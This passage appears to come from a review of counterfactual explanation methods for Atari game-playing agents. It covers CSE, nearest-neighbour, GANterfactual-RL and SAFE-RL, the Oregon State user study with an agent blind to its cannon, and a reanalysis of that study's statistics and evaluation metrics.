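For comparison with CSE in their user experiment, Olson and colleagues also produced counterfactual states without a generator. They stored 25 million frames of an agent's play. Given a query state and a desired action *a*′, a program searches the stored frames in which the agent took that action and returns the one whose internal representation is closest to the query state's:

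*s*′ = the stored frame *s*ᵢ with action *a*′ that minimises ‖*A*(*s*ᵢ) − *A*(*s*)‖

These nearest-neighbour counterfactuals have no drawing errors, but the closest stored frame may be quite different from the query state.

Even 25 million frames cover only a small part of the game. Space Invaders on the Atari starts with 36 aliens, and because each can be alive or dead, there are about 69 billion combinations before counting the positions of the aliens, shots and cannon. An agent reaches only some of these in normal play, but the stored frames will often not include one where the agent took the desired action and the state differs from the query state by a single alien.

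The program also measures closeness by the agent's internal representation, so two frames with nearly the same representation may look very different to a person. This is a particular problem with the flawed agent, whose representation contains no direct information about the cannon. Little in the search favors frames with the cannon in the same place, so the cannon will probably jump around from one image to the next. If so, viewers lose the clue they get from CSE, and may even conclude that the cannon matters to the agent.

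### How real the generated frames looked

In 2019, Olson and colleagues asked 30 undergraduates and members of the local community with no expertise in machine learning to judge how realistic the images were. They played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images in random order from 1 to 6, with 6 the most realistic. Ten images came from the game, ten from CSE and ten from a simpler version of the method.

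The simpler, ablated model had no encoder, discriminator or Wasserstein autoencoder. Its generator redrew each frame from *z* alone, and the researchers changed *z* directly to make the desired action more likely. Its images received an average rating of 1.93, compared with 4.00 for CSE and 4.97 for the real game. The extra networks therefore made the images look much more realistic, although the study doesn't show how much each one contributed.

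The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the ratings for CSE and the real game (*p* = 0.458, one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test). People may still have found one more realistic than the other, since a test can miss a real difference and the average ratings were almost a point apart.

The *p*-value is also hard to reconcile with those averages. If most of the 30 participants had rated the real frames about a point higher, this test would normally have detected the difference. A result this close to chance would require an unusual pattern, such as a minority rating the real frames far higher while everyone else slightly preferred the generated ones. The averages are probably more reliable, and they suggest that CSE's images were fairly realistic but had visible flaws.

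The 2021 paper gives the same three averages and *p*-value, so the ratings appear to come from the 2019 study. The 2019 paper doesn't mention loss clipping, so people may have rated images made without it, and the later images may have looked better. The 2019 paper has no flawed agent, so the ratings don't cover the images made to explain the flawed agent.

After rating the images, the participants watched the agent play a game and had a tutorial on counterfactuals. They then saw ten query states, each with a counterfactual state and an image highlighting the changes. The researchers selected the query states using a formula based on the entropy of the agent's action probabilities. CSE looks for the smallest change in the Wasserstein autoencoder's space that leads to a given action. For each query state, the researchers chose the alternative action for which this change was largest, leaving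 out "stay still".

Participants rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing the counterfactual states. The rating rose for 15 people, fell for eight and stayed the same for seven (*p* = 0.098). Olson and colleagues acknowledged that an objective measure would be better, and in 2021 they used the flawed agent to provide one.

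## The user experiment with the blind agent

In the 2021 experiment, Olson and colleagues split their 60 participants into two groups of 30. One group saw counterfactual states made with CSE, and the other saw nearest-neighbour counterfactuals.

### What the participants did

Participants first played Space Invaders for five minutes to learn the rules and the objects on the screen. They then watched one video of each agent. The researchers told them that one of the two agents had a faulty sensor and asked which it was, with "can't tell" as a third option. This first judgement measures how well people identify the faulty agent without any explanation.

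A tutorial on counterfactuals followed. Olson and colleagues had found in 2019 that the idea was new to many participants and confused some, and that a guided, in-person tutorial helped. The images are hard for newcomers to interpret because viewers must compare a real frame with an alternative one, remember which action goes with each, and infer from the difference what the agent was using.

Participants then went through 20 frames with explanations and answered the question "what does this AI pay attention to?" for each one. Afterwards, the researchers gave each participant a chart tallying their own answers. Participants then judged again which agent was faulty and which of four objects it could not see.

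Suppose a participant says that the first agent pays attention to the aliens in eight frames and the cannon in four, and that the second pays attention to the aliens in nine frames and never to the cannon. Few people would remember those numbers after 20 frames, but with the chart they only have to notice that the second agent has a zero next to the cannon.

### Choosing the frames and the settings

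The choice of frames can make this test easy or hard. The cannon changes in only some of the normal agent's images, so researchers who picked frames by hand could fill the set with those. Olson and colleagues instead use the entropy-based rule from their 2019 paper. After taking one frame, the rule skips the next two time steps to avoid near-identical frames. For each frame, it picks the alternative action that requires the largest change.

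Picking the action this way favours images with visible changes. If an agent is already close to choosing another action, almost nothing has to change, and a viewer learns very little from the resulting image. But the rule also makes viewers less likely to see these close decisions, where a small detail might have determined the agent's choice.

Olson and colleagues also used different settings to make the two agents' images. For the flawed agent, they set λ, the weight on removing information about the action, to 100, twice the usual 50. With a higher λ, more of the picture should change when the action probabilities change. This should have made the cannon more likely to move, if it affected the cannon at all, so the higher λ can't easily explain why the cannon stayed still. But it may have made the aliens and shots change more in the flawed agent's images, which would have made the motionless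 cannon easier to notice. Using the same λ for both agents would have ruled this out.

### Which agent is flawed?

| Answer | CSE, before | CSE, after | Nearest neighbour, before | Nearest neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent (correct) | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

With CSE, ten more people gave the right answer the second time, and only two still blamed the normal agent. With nearest neighbours, five fewer people were right, which left 47 percent of the group correct. The number in this group who blamed the normal agent stayed at nine, while the number who answered "can't tell" rose from two to seven.

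The chart may not have helped the nearest-neighbour group much. If the cannon jumped around in the images of both agents, participants would have concluded that both agents were watching it, and the counts for the two agents would have been similar.

### What can't it see?

Nobody in either group identified the flaw before seeing the explanations. The next table gives the share of participants who picked the right agent and named the cannon.

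| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CSE | 0% | 60% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0% | 17% |
| Expected from guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% |

In groups of 30, these percentages correspond to 18 correct diagnoses with CSE and five with nearest neighbours. Guessing would produce about four on average, and five or more about one time in three. Guessing could therefore easily explain the nearest-neighbour result, but it is very unlikely to explain the CSE result.

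Participants were still much better at detecting the defect than at diagnosing it. Of the 27 people who picked the right agent with CSE, nine named the wrong object. Some may have chosen the barriers, which also do not move. If these nine had been asked to repair the agent, they would have looked for the fault in the wrong place.

### Recalculating the statistics

Olson and colleagues report *p* = 0.0011 for the change in the CSE group and *p* = 0.0009 for the change in the nearest-neighbour group. A *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if only chance were at work, so the evidence of a change looks slightly stronger for the nearest-neighbour group, which got worse. The remaining statistical calculations in this discussion start from the published counts but are not from their paper.

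Both *p*-values match a chi-square goodness-of-fit test that treats the answers before the explanations as the expected counts:

χ² = Σ (after − before)² / before

For CSE this gives

(27 − 17)²/17 + (2 − 10)²/10 + (1 − 3)²/3 ≈ 13.62

and for nearest neighbours

(14 − 19)²/19 + (9 − 9)²/9 + (7 − 2)²/2 ≈ 13.82

With three possible answers, the test has two degrees of freedom, so the *p*-value is *e* to the power −χ²/2. That comes to 0.0011 for CSE and just under 0.0010 for nearest neighbours.

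The test squares the differences, so a fall counts as much as a rise. In the nearest-neighbour group, the "can't tell" answers contribute 12.5 of the test statistic's 13.82, or about nine tenths. The low *p*-value therefore mostly reflects an increase in "can't tell" answers, and it can't support a claim that these explanations improved anyone's judgement.

The "can't tell" answers contribute so much to the chi-square statistic because the formula divides by the initial count, which was only two. The same rise of five from a starting count of ten would have contributed 2.5. Statisticians warn against using the test with such small groups. A well-known rule of thumb in NIST's *Chi-square goodness-of-fit test* is that every group should have at least five data points, and the minimum in Penn State's *Lesson 16* is an expected count of five. The expected counts for "can't tell" were three and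 two.

The test also treats the first answers as exact rates known in advance, although they came from 30 people and another 30 might have answered differently. Comparing the "before" and "after" answers as two samples, each with its own uncertainty, gives *p* = 0.014 for CSE and *p* = 0.17 for nearest neighbours. This comparison is still not quite right, because it assumes that different people answered each time.

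#### A test for people who answer twice

McNemar's test is meant for this situation. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to assess medical AI models, recommends it for comparing answers before and after an intervention, because the simple chi-square test assumes independent observations. McNemar's test counts only the people who switched from a wrong answer to the right one or the reverse. If the explanations made no difference, the two kinds of switch would be equally likely.

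Suppose *b* people switch to the right answer and *c* people switch away from it. Let *n* = *b* + *c* be the total number of switches and *m* the smaller of *b* and *c*. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the exact two-sided *p*-value as

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If *b* and *c* are equal, *p* is 1.

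The published totals give only the difference between *b* and *c*, which is ten for CSE. But they also limit what could have happened. Thirteen people in the CSE group did not have the right answer at first, so at most 13 can have switched to it. Three did not have it at the end, so at most three can have switched away. That leaves four possibilities:

| Switched to the right answer | Switched away from it | Exact *p* | Mid-*p* |
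|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.007 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.021 | 0.013 |

The improvement with CSE is thus statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level whichever way people switched, though the p-value may be much higher than the reported 0.0011.

The last column uses the mid-*p* version of the test, which is less conservative because it subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's *p*-value. Fagerland and colleagues recommend it because the exact test misses too many real differences. A test at the 5 percent level should give a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. In their scenarios with 10 to 30 pairs, the false alarm rate averaged 0.9 percent for the exact test and 2.1 percent for the mid-*p* version. The mid-*p* rate never exceeded 5 percent in any of their 9,595 scenarios.

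For nearest neighbours, the exact *p*-value lies between 0.06 and 0.44. It is lowest if five people switched away from the right answer and nobody switched to it, and highest if 16 switched away and 11 switched to it. The mid-*p* value is below 0.05 only in the first case, where it is 0.03. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the nearest-neighbour images changed how many people were right.

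#### Comparing the two groups

The clearest result is the difference between the groups after the explanations. With CSE, 27 of 30 people were right, compared with 14 of 30 with nearest neighbours. That is a difference of 43 percentage points, with an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from 23 to 64. These answers come from different people, so pairing doesn't matter, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives *p* ≈ 0.0006. For diagnosis, 18 people were right with CSE and five with nearest neighbours (*p* ≈ 0.001).

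This comparison also suggests that the improvement between the "before" and "after" figures did not come simply from thinking about the agents for longer. Both groups had the tutorial, the 20 frames and the chart, but only one improved.

The experiment provides less evidence about how CSE compares with having no explanation. If the nearest-neighbour images confused people, that confusion accounts for some of the 43-point gap. A third group could have spent the same time watching more of the agents' games. If that group had also reached 90 percent, CSE's images would have added nothing beyond the extra viewing time.

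### What the videos gave away

The first judgement also tested whether the planted flaw was visible in the agent's play. If it was not, people who chose an agent after watching the videos should have been right about half the time. Five of the 60 participants said "can't tell", and 36 of the other 55 (65 percent) chose correctly. A result at least this far from half, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time.

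That is modest evidence against the claim that the two agents' play looked equally normal. The hidden bullets or the longer training may have affected how the flawed agent played.

The hint may equally come from the particular videos. If all the participants watched the same two recordings, an unlucky early death in one of them could have made that agent look faulty to everyone. The calculation treats the 55 choices as independent evidence about the agents, which they would not be in that case.

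None of the 36 people who chose the right agent then named the cannon as the object it could not see. If they had picked at random from the four objects, about nine would have named the cannon, and the chance of none doing so would be roughly 1 in 30,000. Something must have drawn them to the other objects, unless the researchers asked the first time without offering a list. The cannon moves and fires throughout the video, so viewers probably assume that the agent knows where it is. When the cannon gets hit, they would naturally suspect that the agent failed to see the bullet.

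Diagnosis therefore measures what the explanations added better than detection does. In the CSE group, 17 of the 27 correct detections could have come from people who had already chosen the right agent from the videos, but the videos alone could not account for any of the 18 correct diagnoses.

### How the task helped the participants

Participants knew that exactly one of the two agents had a fault and that the fault was in a sensor. Someone checking an unfamiliar agent would not know this. Participants had only two agents and four objects to choose from, so there were eight possible answers.

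In their 2019 paper, Olson and colleagues describe their goal as a tool for acceptance testing, in which a user decides whether an agent is fit for use. The user would watch a replay of the agent's play, stop at key frames and ask for counterfactual states, to judge whether the agent had picked up the relevant parts of the screen. The user would have much less information than the experiment's participants, because there would be only one agent, which might have any fault or none.

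A user can also suspect an agent that has nothing wrong with it. A tester who catches nearly all the faulty agents can still suspect mostly healthy ones. For example, if ten of 200 agents are faulty, and a tester suspects nine of those ten and one in ten of the 190 healthy agents, then 19 of the 28 suspected agents are healthy. The Oregon State experiment could not measure this mistake because one agent was always faulty, so participants who blamed an agent only had to blame the right one.

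#### A healthy agent for comparison

Participants could judge the flawed agent's images against the normal agent's. The cannon moved in some of the normal agent's images, so the fact that it stayed still in the flawed agent's images was informative.

Comparing the two agents also gives some protection against drawing errors. Olson and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that the errors CSE introduces make its explanations less faithful, although they found most of them minor. If the generator loses shots about equally often for both agents, the error raises both counts on the chart but leaves the difference between them intact. Someone with only one agent would have no way to spot the error.

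#### The chart and the highlights

Both groups had the chart, so the chart alone can't explain the higher score with CSE. But it may have made the difference between the methods much larger. Each CSE image provides only a little evidence about the cannon, and people are bad at adding up many small pieces of evidence in their heads. The chart did this for them. Since no group saw the images without the chart, the experiment doesn't show whether people can find the flaw from the images alone.

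Gyevnar and Towers warn that if people are asked which changes to a game would alter an agent's action, a counterfactual explanation would often contain the answer, so they wouldn't have to think. The planted-flaw task mostly avoids this, because no single image identifies the object the agent can't see. The chart partly brings the problem back, because a participant who has described the images correctly need only look for the lowest number. People can also learn what kind of fault to look for just from being asked what each agent pays attention to.

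The highlights make the task even easier, because they use bright colour to show a small shift of the cannon that participants could easily miss between two busy frames. A participant could answer by checking for colour on the cannon, without considering which action the agent took or why. The same overlay would be little help with a real frame from another moment, because so much would differ that it would cover a large part of the screen.

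The images didn't need to be correct about the agent's decisions for this purpose. Huber and colleagues later found that CSE's images often don't make the agent take the intended action.

#### One flaw, one game and one pair of agents

All 60 participants judged the same two agents, so the *p*-values account for variation between people but not between agents. Training involves chance, and if the researchers had trained both agents again, the normal agent might have relied less on its cannon, or CSE might have moved the flawed agent's cannon in a few images. The researchers could have reduced this uncertainty by training ten pairs of agents and showing each pair to six people, but not by recruiting more people to judge the same pair.

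The flaw involves only the cannon, a single object in a known place, and an agent either receives its pixels or doesn't. A list of four objects couldn't describe other kinds of fault, such as seeing an object but misjudging its speed, or paying attention to aliens only on the left. Space Invaders also has few kinds of object, which keeps both the list and the chart short.

Olson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their rule for selecting frames was rough and that finding the most informative frames and actions would need deeper investigation.

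### Is no explanation better than a bad one?

Olson and colleagues conclude more broadly from the nearest-neighbour group that giving people no explanation is better than giving them a bad one. This is plausible, but the evidence here is a net loss of five correct answers, which could well be chance.

The loss may not have been harmful. The same number of people blamed the wrong agent before and after, and the net change was entirely towards "can't tell". Someone who had picked an agent on a hunch from the video, and then saw 20 examples with no clear pattern, had good reason to become less sure. When deciding whether to use an agent or test it further, "can't tell" is also a safer answer than a confident mistake.

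In their Ms. Pacman experiment, Towers and colleagues found a clearer case of people being misled. When people saw saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life as fast as possible was trying to eat dots. The researchers suggest that people and the network disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal, so people read the maps consistently but wrongly. However, the experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show that the maps were worse than no explanation.

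All 60 participants in the Oregon State experiment called the explanations useful, including the 16 in the nearest-neighbour group who could not name the flawed agent at the end. If Olson and colleagues had asked only whether the explanations were useful, CSE and nearest neighbours would have tied at 100 percent. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar gap between opinions and results. It compared explanations that users could act on with placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but give users nothing to act on, and with no explanation. The actionable explanations clearly improved users' scores, but users' survey answers did not reliably separate the three conditions.

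## Computational checks on the same two agents

Researchers can check whether a counterfactual state works by giving it to the agent and recording which action the agent chooses. In 2023, Huber and colleagues, including Olson, ran this check on the same two Space Invaders agents, testing both CSE and their own method, GANterfactual-RL.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL borrows from image translation, in which a network learns, for example, to turn a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra while leaving the background alone. Huber and colleagues group game frames by what the agent did in them. All the frames in which it moved left form one domain, all those in which it moved right form another, and so on. The domain for action *a*ᵢ is

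*A*ᵢ = {*s* : π(*s*) = *a*ᵢ}

To explain why the agent moved left instead of right, the method translates the frame from the "left" domain into the "right" domain.

The translating network is StarGAN, which handles many domains at once. Its generator, *G*, takes a frame *s* and a target action *a*′ and produces a new frame, *G*(*s*, *a*′). A discriminator has two outputs. *D*ˢʳᶜ scores how much the frame looks like the real game, and *D*ᶜˡˢ estimates which action the agent would take in it. Three losses train the two networks.

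The adversarial loss makes the frames look real:

*L*(adversarial) = average *D*ˢʳᶜ(*s*) − average *D*ˢʳᶜ(*G*(*s*, *a*′)) − λ × average (‖∇*D*ˢʳᶜ(*ŝ*)‖ − 1)²

The first two terms give the gap between the scores of real and generated frames. The discriminator learns to widen this gap and the generator learns to close it. The last term keeps training stable by stopping the score from changing too abruptly. In this term, *ŝ* is a random blend of a real and a generated frame.

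The classification loss has one part for each network:

*L*(real) = average of −log *D*ᶜˡˢ(*a* | *s*)

*L*(generated) = average of −log *D*ᶜˡˢ(*a*′ | *G*(*s*, *a*′))

The first part trains the discriminator to predict the agent's action from real frames. The second trains the generator to produce frames for which the discriminator predicts the target action. CSE has no equivalent of the second part. But *D*ᶜˡˢ only imitates the agent, so the generator can produce a frame for which *D*ᶜˡˢ predicts the target action but which would not change what the agent does.

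The reconstruction loss keeps the changes small:

*L*(reconstruction) = average of ‖*s* − *G*(*G*(*s*, *a*′), *a*)‖₁

The generator translates the frame to the target action and back again, and one loss adds up the differences between the result and the original frame. If the generator removes an alien in the first translation, it has to put the alien back in the right place using only the altered frame and the original action. A change that doesn't help with the target action therefore risks increasing this loss without any benefit. Huber and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the classification loss.

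The method needs only recorded frames and actions, whereas CSE also needs the agent's internal numbers *z*.

### Cleaning the training data

An agent's recorded games make poor training data because consecutive frames are nearly identical, the same situations recur from game to game, and the agent uses some actions much more than others. Huber and colleagues gave the agent a one-in-five chance of acting randomly at each step, and discarded the frames where it did. They then removed duplicates and cut the frames for each action to a similar number.

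For one of the Pacman agents, training the generator without these cleaning steps lowered the share of images that produced the intended action from 59 to 45 percent.

They set aside 500 frames for each of the six actions as a test set and deleted any copies of those frames from the training data. This left 382,989 of the normal agent's 400,000 frames and 376,711 of the flawed agent's. The flawed agent lost about 6,000 more, possibly because it returns to the same screens more often. That would fit an agent that relies on fixed habits to make up for not seeing its cannon. They did not remove other duplicates or balance the actions for Space Invaders, because they wanted results comparable with the Olson group's.

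### Validity, proximity and sparsity

Huber and colleagues used three measures of quality, along with the time needed to make an image. If *N* is the number of images tested and *N*ᵀ the number that make the agent take the intended action, then

validity = *N*ᵀ / *N*

Proximity and sparsity both compare the generated frame with the query state. Let *S* be the number of colour values in a frame, three for each pixel, with each value between 0 and 255. Then

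proximity = 1 − ‖*s* − *G*(*s*, *a*′)‖₁ / (255 × *S*)

sparsity = 1 − ‖*s* − *G*(*s*, *a*′)‖₀ / *S*

The first formula adds up the sizes of the changes, while the second only counts how many values changed. Both equal 1 for an exact copy of the query state, but that copy would have a validity of zero because the agent would do what it did before. The measures are therefore useful only in combination.

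| Agent | Method | Validity | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | GANterfactual-RL | 0.70 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 0.011 |
| Normal | CSE | 0.18 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 6.180 |
| Flawed | GANterfactual-RL | 0.53 | 0.998 | 0.96 | 0.011 |
| Flawed | CSE | 0.17 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.020 |

GANterfactual-RL did better on every measure, with by far the largest margin on validity. The proximity scores are all close to 1 partly because most of the Space Invaders screen is black, so any two frames are alike in most places.

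In the user experiment, CSE's doubled weight λ for the flawed agent could have made the motionless cannon easier to notice. Huber and colleagues trained CSE with the published code and settings, and its images changed only 6 percent of the colour values for the flawed agent, compared with 11 percent for the normal one. If they kept the doubled weight, these sparsity scores are evidence against that concern. They don't rule it out, because sparsity counts a colour shift too small to see the same as a pixel of a vanished alien.

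None of the three measures directly penalises drawing errors. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* shows a CSE frame with Ms. Pac-Man missing, beside a GANterfactual-RL frame in which she is still only partly visible.

### Validity close to chance

About five in six of CSE's images failed to produce the intended action. Huber and colleagues defend their own scores by pointing out that it is harder to make an agent choose a particular action when it has five or six options than when it has two. A calculation that is not in their paper shows that the same point makes CSE's scores look worse.

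In most of these tests, CSE's images may not have steered the agent at all, because its validity scores were close to chance. If the agent's response were unrelated to the requested action, and researchers requested all six actions equally often, the two would match one time in six, giving a validity of 0.167. CSE scored 0.17 and 0.18. If researchers never requested the agent's original action, the two would match by chance at most one time in five. The three Pacman agents had five actions, so the first calculation gives 0.20 for them. CSE scored 0.20, 0.20 and 0.28 on these agents, while GANterfactual-RL scored between 0.46 and 0.59.

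Feeding the agents repeated frames could have lowered the scores. The agents choose an action from four successive frames, but both generators produced only one, so Huber and colleagues gave each agent four identical copies of it. Nothing moves across these copies, so the agent can't tell which way a bullet is travelling. Agents never see four identical frames in the middle of ordinary play, so a change of action might come from the lack of motion instead of the edit.

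Researchers could measure the effect of freezing by testing it on real frames. They would take frames where the agent moved right, feed it four copies of each, and count how often it still moved right. If it did so only 75 percent of the time, a validity of 0.70 would be close to the best any method could achieve. Freezing can't fully explain CSE's low scores, though, because GANterfactual-RL's images went through the same procedure.

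Validity is also a strict measure. Suppose an image raises the probability of "move right" from 5 to 40 percent, but "move left" is still at 45 percent. The image counts as a failure, even though it has captured something that influences the agent. If CSE often produced such near misses, its target action should have been the most probable one more often than chance.

### How people found the flaw anyway

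In the user experiment, 27 of the 30 people who saw CSE's images picked out the flawed agent, without any way of knowing which images made the agent take the intended action. If the images had the validity that Huber and colleagues measured, only three or four of the 20 would have done so. The real number may have been different, since Huber and colleagues retrained the generator and tested it on other frames.

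Participants needed to notice a difference in how often the cannon changed, which they could do without reading the action written beside the image. Swapping all the labels, so that "move right" appeared where "move left" belonged, would not change the answers of participants who looked only at the cannon. A method can therefore pass the test by leaving one object unchanged, even if it is wrong about what would change the agent's decision.

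The images were faithful on the point that mattered, but that point covers only one object. If an image shows the flawed agent moving right because an alien is missing, when the agent would in fact still move left, the test would not detect the error.

Huber and colleagues also attribute CSE's success to its leaving irrelevant objects unchanged. The images from their own method, GANterfactual-RL, likewise leave the flawed agent's cannon unchanged, so they conclude that it is "similarly effective for identifying the flawed agent".

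The study did not test this on people, whose only task was to judge Pacman agents. It could be wrong because GANterfactual-RL makes smaller changes, altering 3 percent of the colour values for the normal agent, against 11 percent for CSE. If GANterfactual-RL also changes the normal agent's cannon less often, viewers will have less to help them tell the two agents apart. It could then do worse in the user experiment despite being better on all the computational measures.

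Researchers could settle part of this question without participants by calculating what share of the changes in each counterfactual image falls inside the masked strip, then comparing the two agents. Changes inside the strip cannot affect the flawed agent's action, so a perfect counterfactual state for that agent would have none there. Results from all the test frames would be stronger evidence than the example images in the paper.

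### A generator that never moves the cannon

A generator could get a perfect score on a test that used only the flawed agent if it drew the cannon in its original position in every image, for every agent. This could happen if its training data contained too few cannon positions, or if its designers pasted the bottom of the original frame back in to avoid drawing errors. People who saw its images would correctly conclude that the flawed agent can't see its cannon, but they would conclude the same about a healthy agent.

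A standard rule of probability describes how much a motionless cannon is worth as evidence:

odds of blindness afterwards = odds beforehand × *P*(still | blind) / *P*(still | sighted)

"Still" means that the cannon never changes in any of the images. With the imaginary generator, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. If the cannon stayed still for every blind agent but only one sighted agent in five, the odds would rise fivefold. The published experiments give good reason to think that *P*(still | blind) is high for CSE, but the method's value depends equally on *P*(still | sighted), its false-alarm rate.

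Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured false alarms of this kind in image classifiers. They planted a flaw by, for example, adding a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, so that the network learned to rely on the tag. To confirm the flaw, they added the tag to other X-rays and counted a network as defective if its answer switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 percent of the time.

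Next they gave both networks images with the added tag and compared the resulting saliency maps with the correct map for the defective network, which highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is about 0 for unrelated maps and 1 for identical ones. On a dog-breed recognition task, a method called Guided Backprop scored 0.88 for the defective network, the best of the four methods they tried, but it also scored 0.81 for the normal network, which did not use the tag. Guided Backprop highlights the tag almost as strongly when the network doesn't rely on it as when it does, and a test without a normal network would have ranked the method first.

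They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew what kind of flaw to look for. None of the three types of explanation led the uninformed participants to reject the defective classifiers conclusively. The only type that worked for the informed participants was a method that scores how much the network relies on concepts chosen in advance. Those who saw it gave defective classifiers a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for those who saw no explanation. The Oregon State participants were also informed, since they knew that the fault was in a sensor. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help to detect flaws that nobody has described in advance.

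#### Controls for the blind-agent test

The imaginary generator shows why the test needs a normal agent, and both Space Invaders studies had one. If the cannon moves in the normal agent's images, the generator can at least move it.

One normal agent is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. If researchers test *n* normal agents and see no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This upper limit is 95 percent for one agent, 26 percent for ten and 10 percent for thirty. The training program for the agents is public, so training more would mainly take computing time.

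The generators also need the same settings, which Olson and colleagues did not use. Huber and colleagues did use the same settings for GANterfactual-RL, so different settings can't explain why the cannon stayed still in the images it generated.

Finally, researchers need agents that are blind to other objects. A generator that draws aliens well and everything else badly, and tends to leave the cannon in place when it has little information, might pass the cannon test. But it would also suggest "the cannon" for an agent that can't see bullets. The other blind agents, which Olson and colleagues discarded, could help detect this. The one that couldn't see the barriers played well and could see its cannon, so the cannon should move in some of its images. If the cannon never moved, that would be a false alarm.

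| Control | Mistake it would expose | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal agent | The generator never moves the cannon | Yes | Yes, the same one |
| Many normal agents | The cannon often stays still for healthy agents | No | No |
| Equal generator settings | The settings keep the cannon still | No | Yes, for GANterfactual-RL |
| Agents blind to other objects | The images suggest the cannon whatever the flaw | No | No |

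These controls all assume that the normal agent uses the sight of its cannon. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) checks a similar assumption in driving models that also output reasons for their actions. The researchers remove from the camera image the object cited in the model's reason, run the model again, and measure how far the planned path shifts. They compare this with the shift after blanking the whole image, which shows how much the model depends on vision at all. Researchers could test the normal Atari agent in the same way by covering its cannon and comparing the effect with that of a black screen.

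### Later generators

Researchers have built several counterfactual methods since 2023, but they seem to have tested them only on agents without a planted flaw. The closest comparison is in *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024), which tested its own method alongside CSE and GANterfactual-RL on three new Space Invaders agents that could all see the whole screen.

SAFE-RL changes the training in two main ways. It generates all four of the frames that the agent receives, to avoid the problem of identical copies, and it puts the agent itself in the classification loss in place of an imitation. It also uses a saliency map *m*, with values from 0 to 1, to discourage changes in places that the map marks as unimportant:

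*L*(fuse) = average of ‖(*s* − *s*′) × (1 − *m*)‖₁

The table gives the validity for each agent, with the share of the image that changed in brackets. Each agent is named after the algorithm that trained it.

| Agent | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 100% (53%) | 30% (24%) | 46% (20%) |
| PPO | 100% (66%) | 35% (20%) | 57% (17%) |
| A2C | 71% (71%) | 34% (22%) | 48% (14%) |

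CSE went from the lowest validity to the highest, and GANterfactual-RL's validity fell by about half. The two studies used different agents, and Samadi and colleagues searched for good settings for CSE, whereas the earlier study reused the original ones. A method's validity evidently depends heavily on the agent and the set-up.

CSE's perfect scores are also misleading. Samadi and colleagues report that it had overfitted and was producing repeated scenes. In the extreme case, a generator could memorise one frame for each action and return it whenever someone asked for that action. Its validity would be 100 percent and its frames could look perfectly real, but they would not depend on the query state.

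Such a generator would fail the blind-agent test. The cannon would rarely be in the same place in the memorised frame as in the query state, so it would appear to move in almost every image for both agents. So high validity isn't enough for people to find the planted flaw, and it isn't necessary either.

SAFE-RL might do well on the test, but its success would depend partly on the saliency map. If the map leaves out the cannon for the flawed agent, the loss keeps the cannon still, as it should. If the map also leaves out the cannon for a healthy agent that relies on the cannon, the loss keeps it still there too, and the healthy agent wrongly appears flawed. A real design could therefore behave much like the imaginary generator that never moves the cannon.

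*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) takes the simpler approach of erasing the parts of the frame that its importance map ranks highest. In the submarine game Seaquest, erasing a shark changed the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. Erasing an object can show that it matters, but not how the agent would respond if the object were somewhere else.

Other methods search through sequences of play instead of generating images. *ACTER* (2024) looks for sequences of actions that would have avoided a failure. These show a user what the agent should have done but don't directly identify an object it can't see. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares a version of GANterfactual-RL for non-image data with three variants of RACCER, a method that looks for states the agent could reach. In a simulated bike-sharing scheme,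 all the RACCER states met basic constraints, such as a station not holding more bikes than it has room for, compared with only 82 percent of the GANterfactual-RL states. RACCER took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, while GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond after many hours of training.

Using reachable states would cause a different problem in Space Invaders. The search has to play a few steps from the query state to reach one in which the agent acts differently, and four of the six actions move the cannon. The cannon would therefore often change position even for an agent that can't see it, so viewers would lose the clue that revealed the flawed agent.

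## Other agents with planted flaws

Before Olson and colleagues took information away from an agent, Greydanus and colleagues at the same university had given one information it should not have had, to test whether saliency maps would reveal that it was cheating. Other researchers have planted defects in an agent's rewards or damaged its network directly. These experiments help show how much the blind-cannon result depends on the kind of flaw.

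### An agent that copies the answers

Greydanus and colleagues started with a strong "expert" agent for each of Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame, whose brightness showed which action the expert was most likely to take. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices. An agent can do this by reading the hints and ignoring the rest of the screen, but it will then play well only when the hints are present. The researchers called these agents overfit. They trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so the controls had to learn from the game itself.

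They stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human baselines. They could not tell the overfit agents from the control agents by watching them play.

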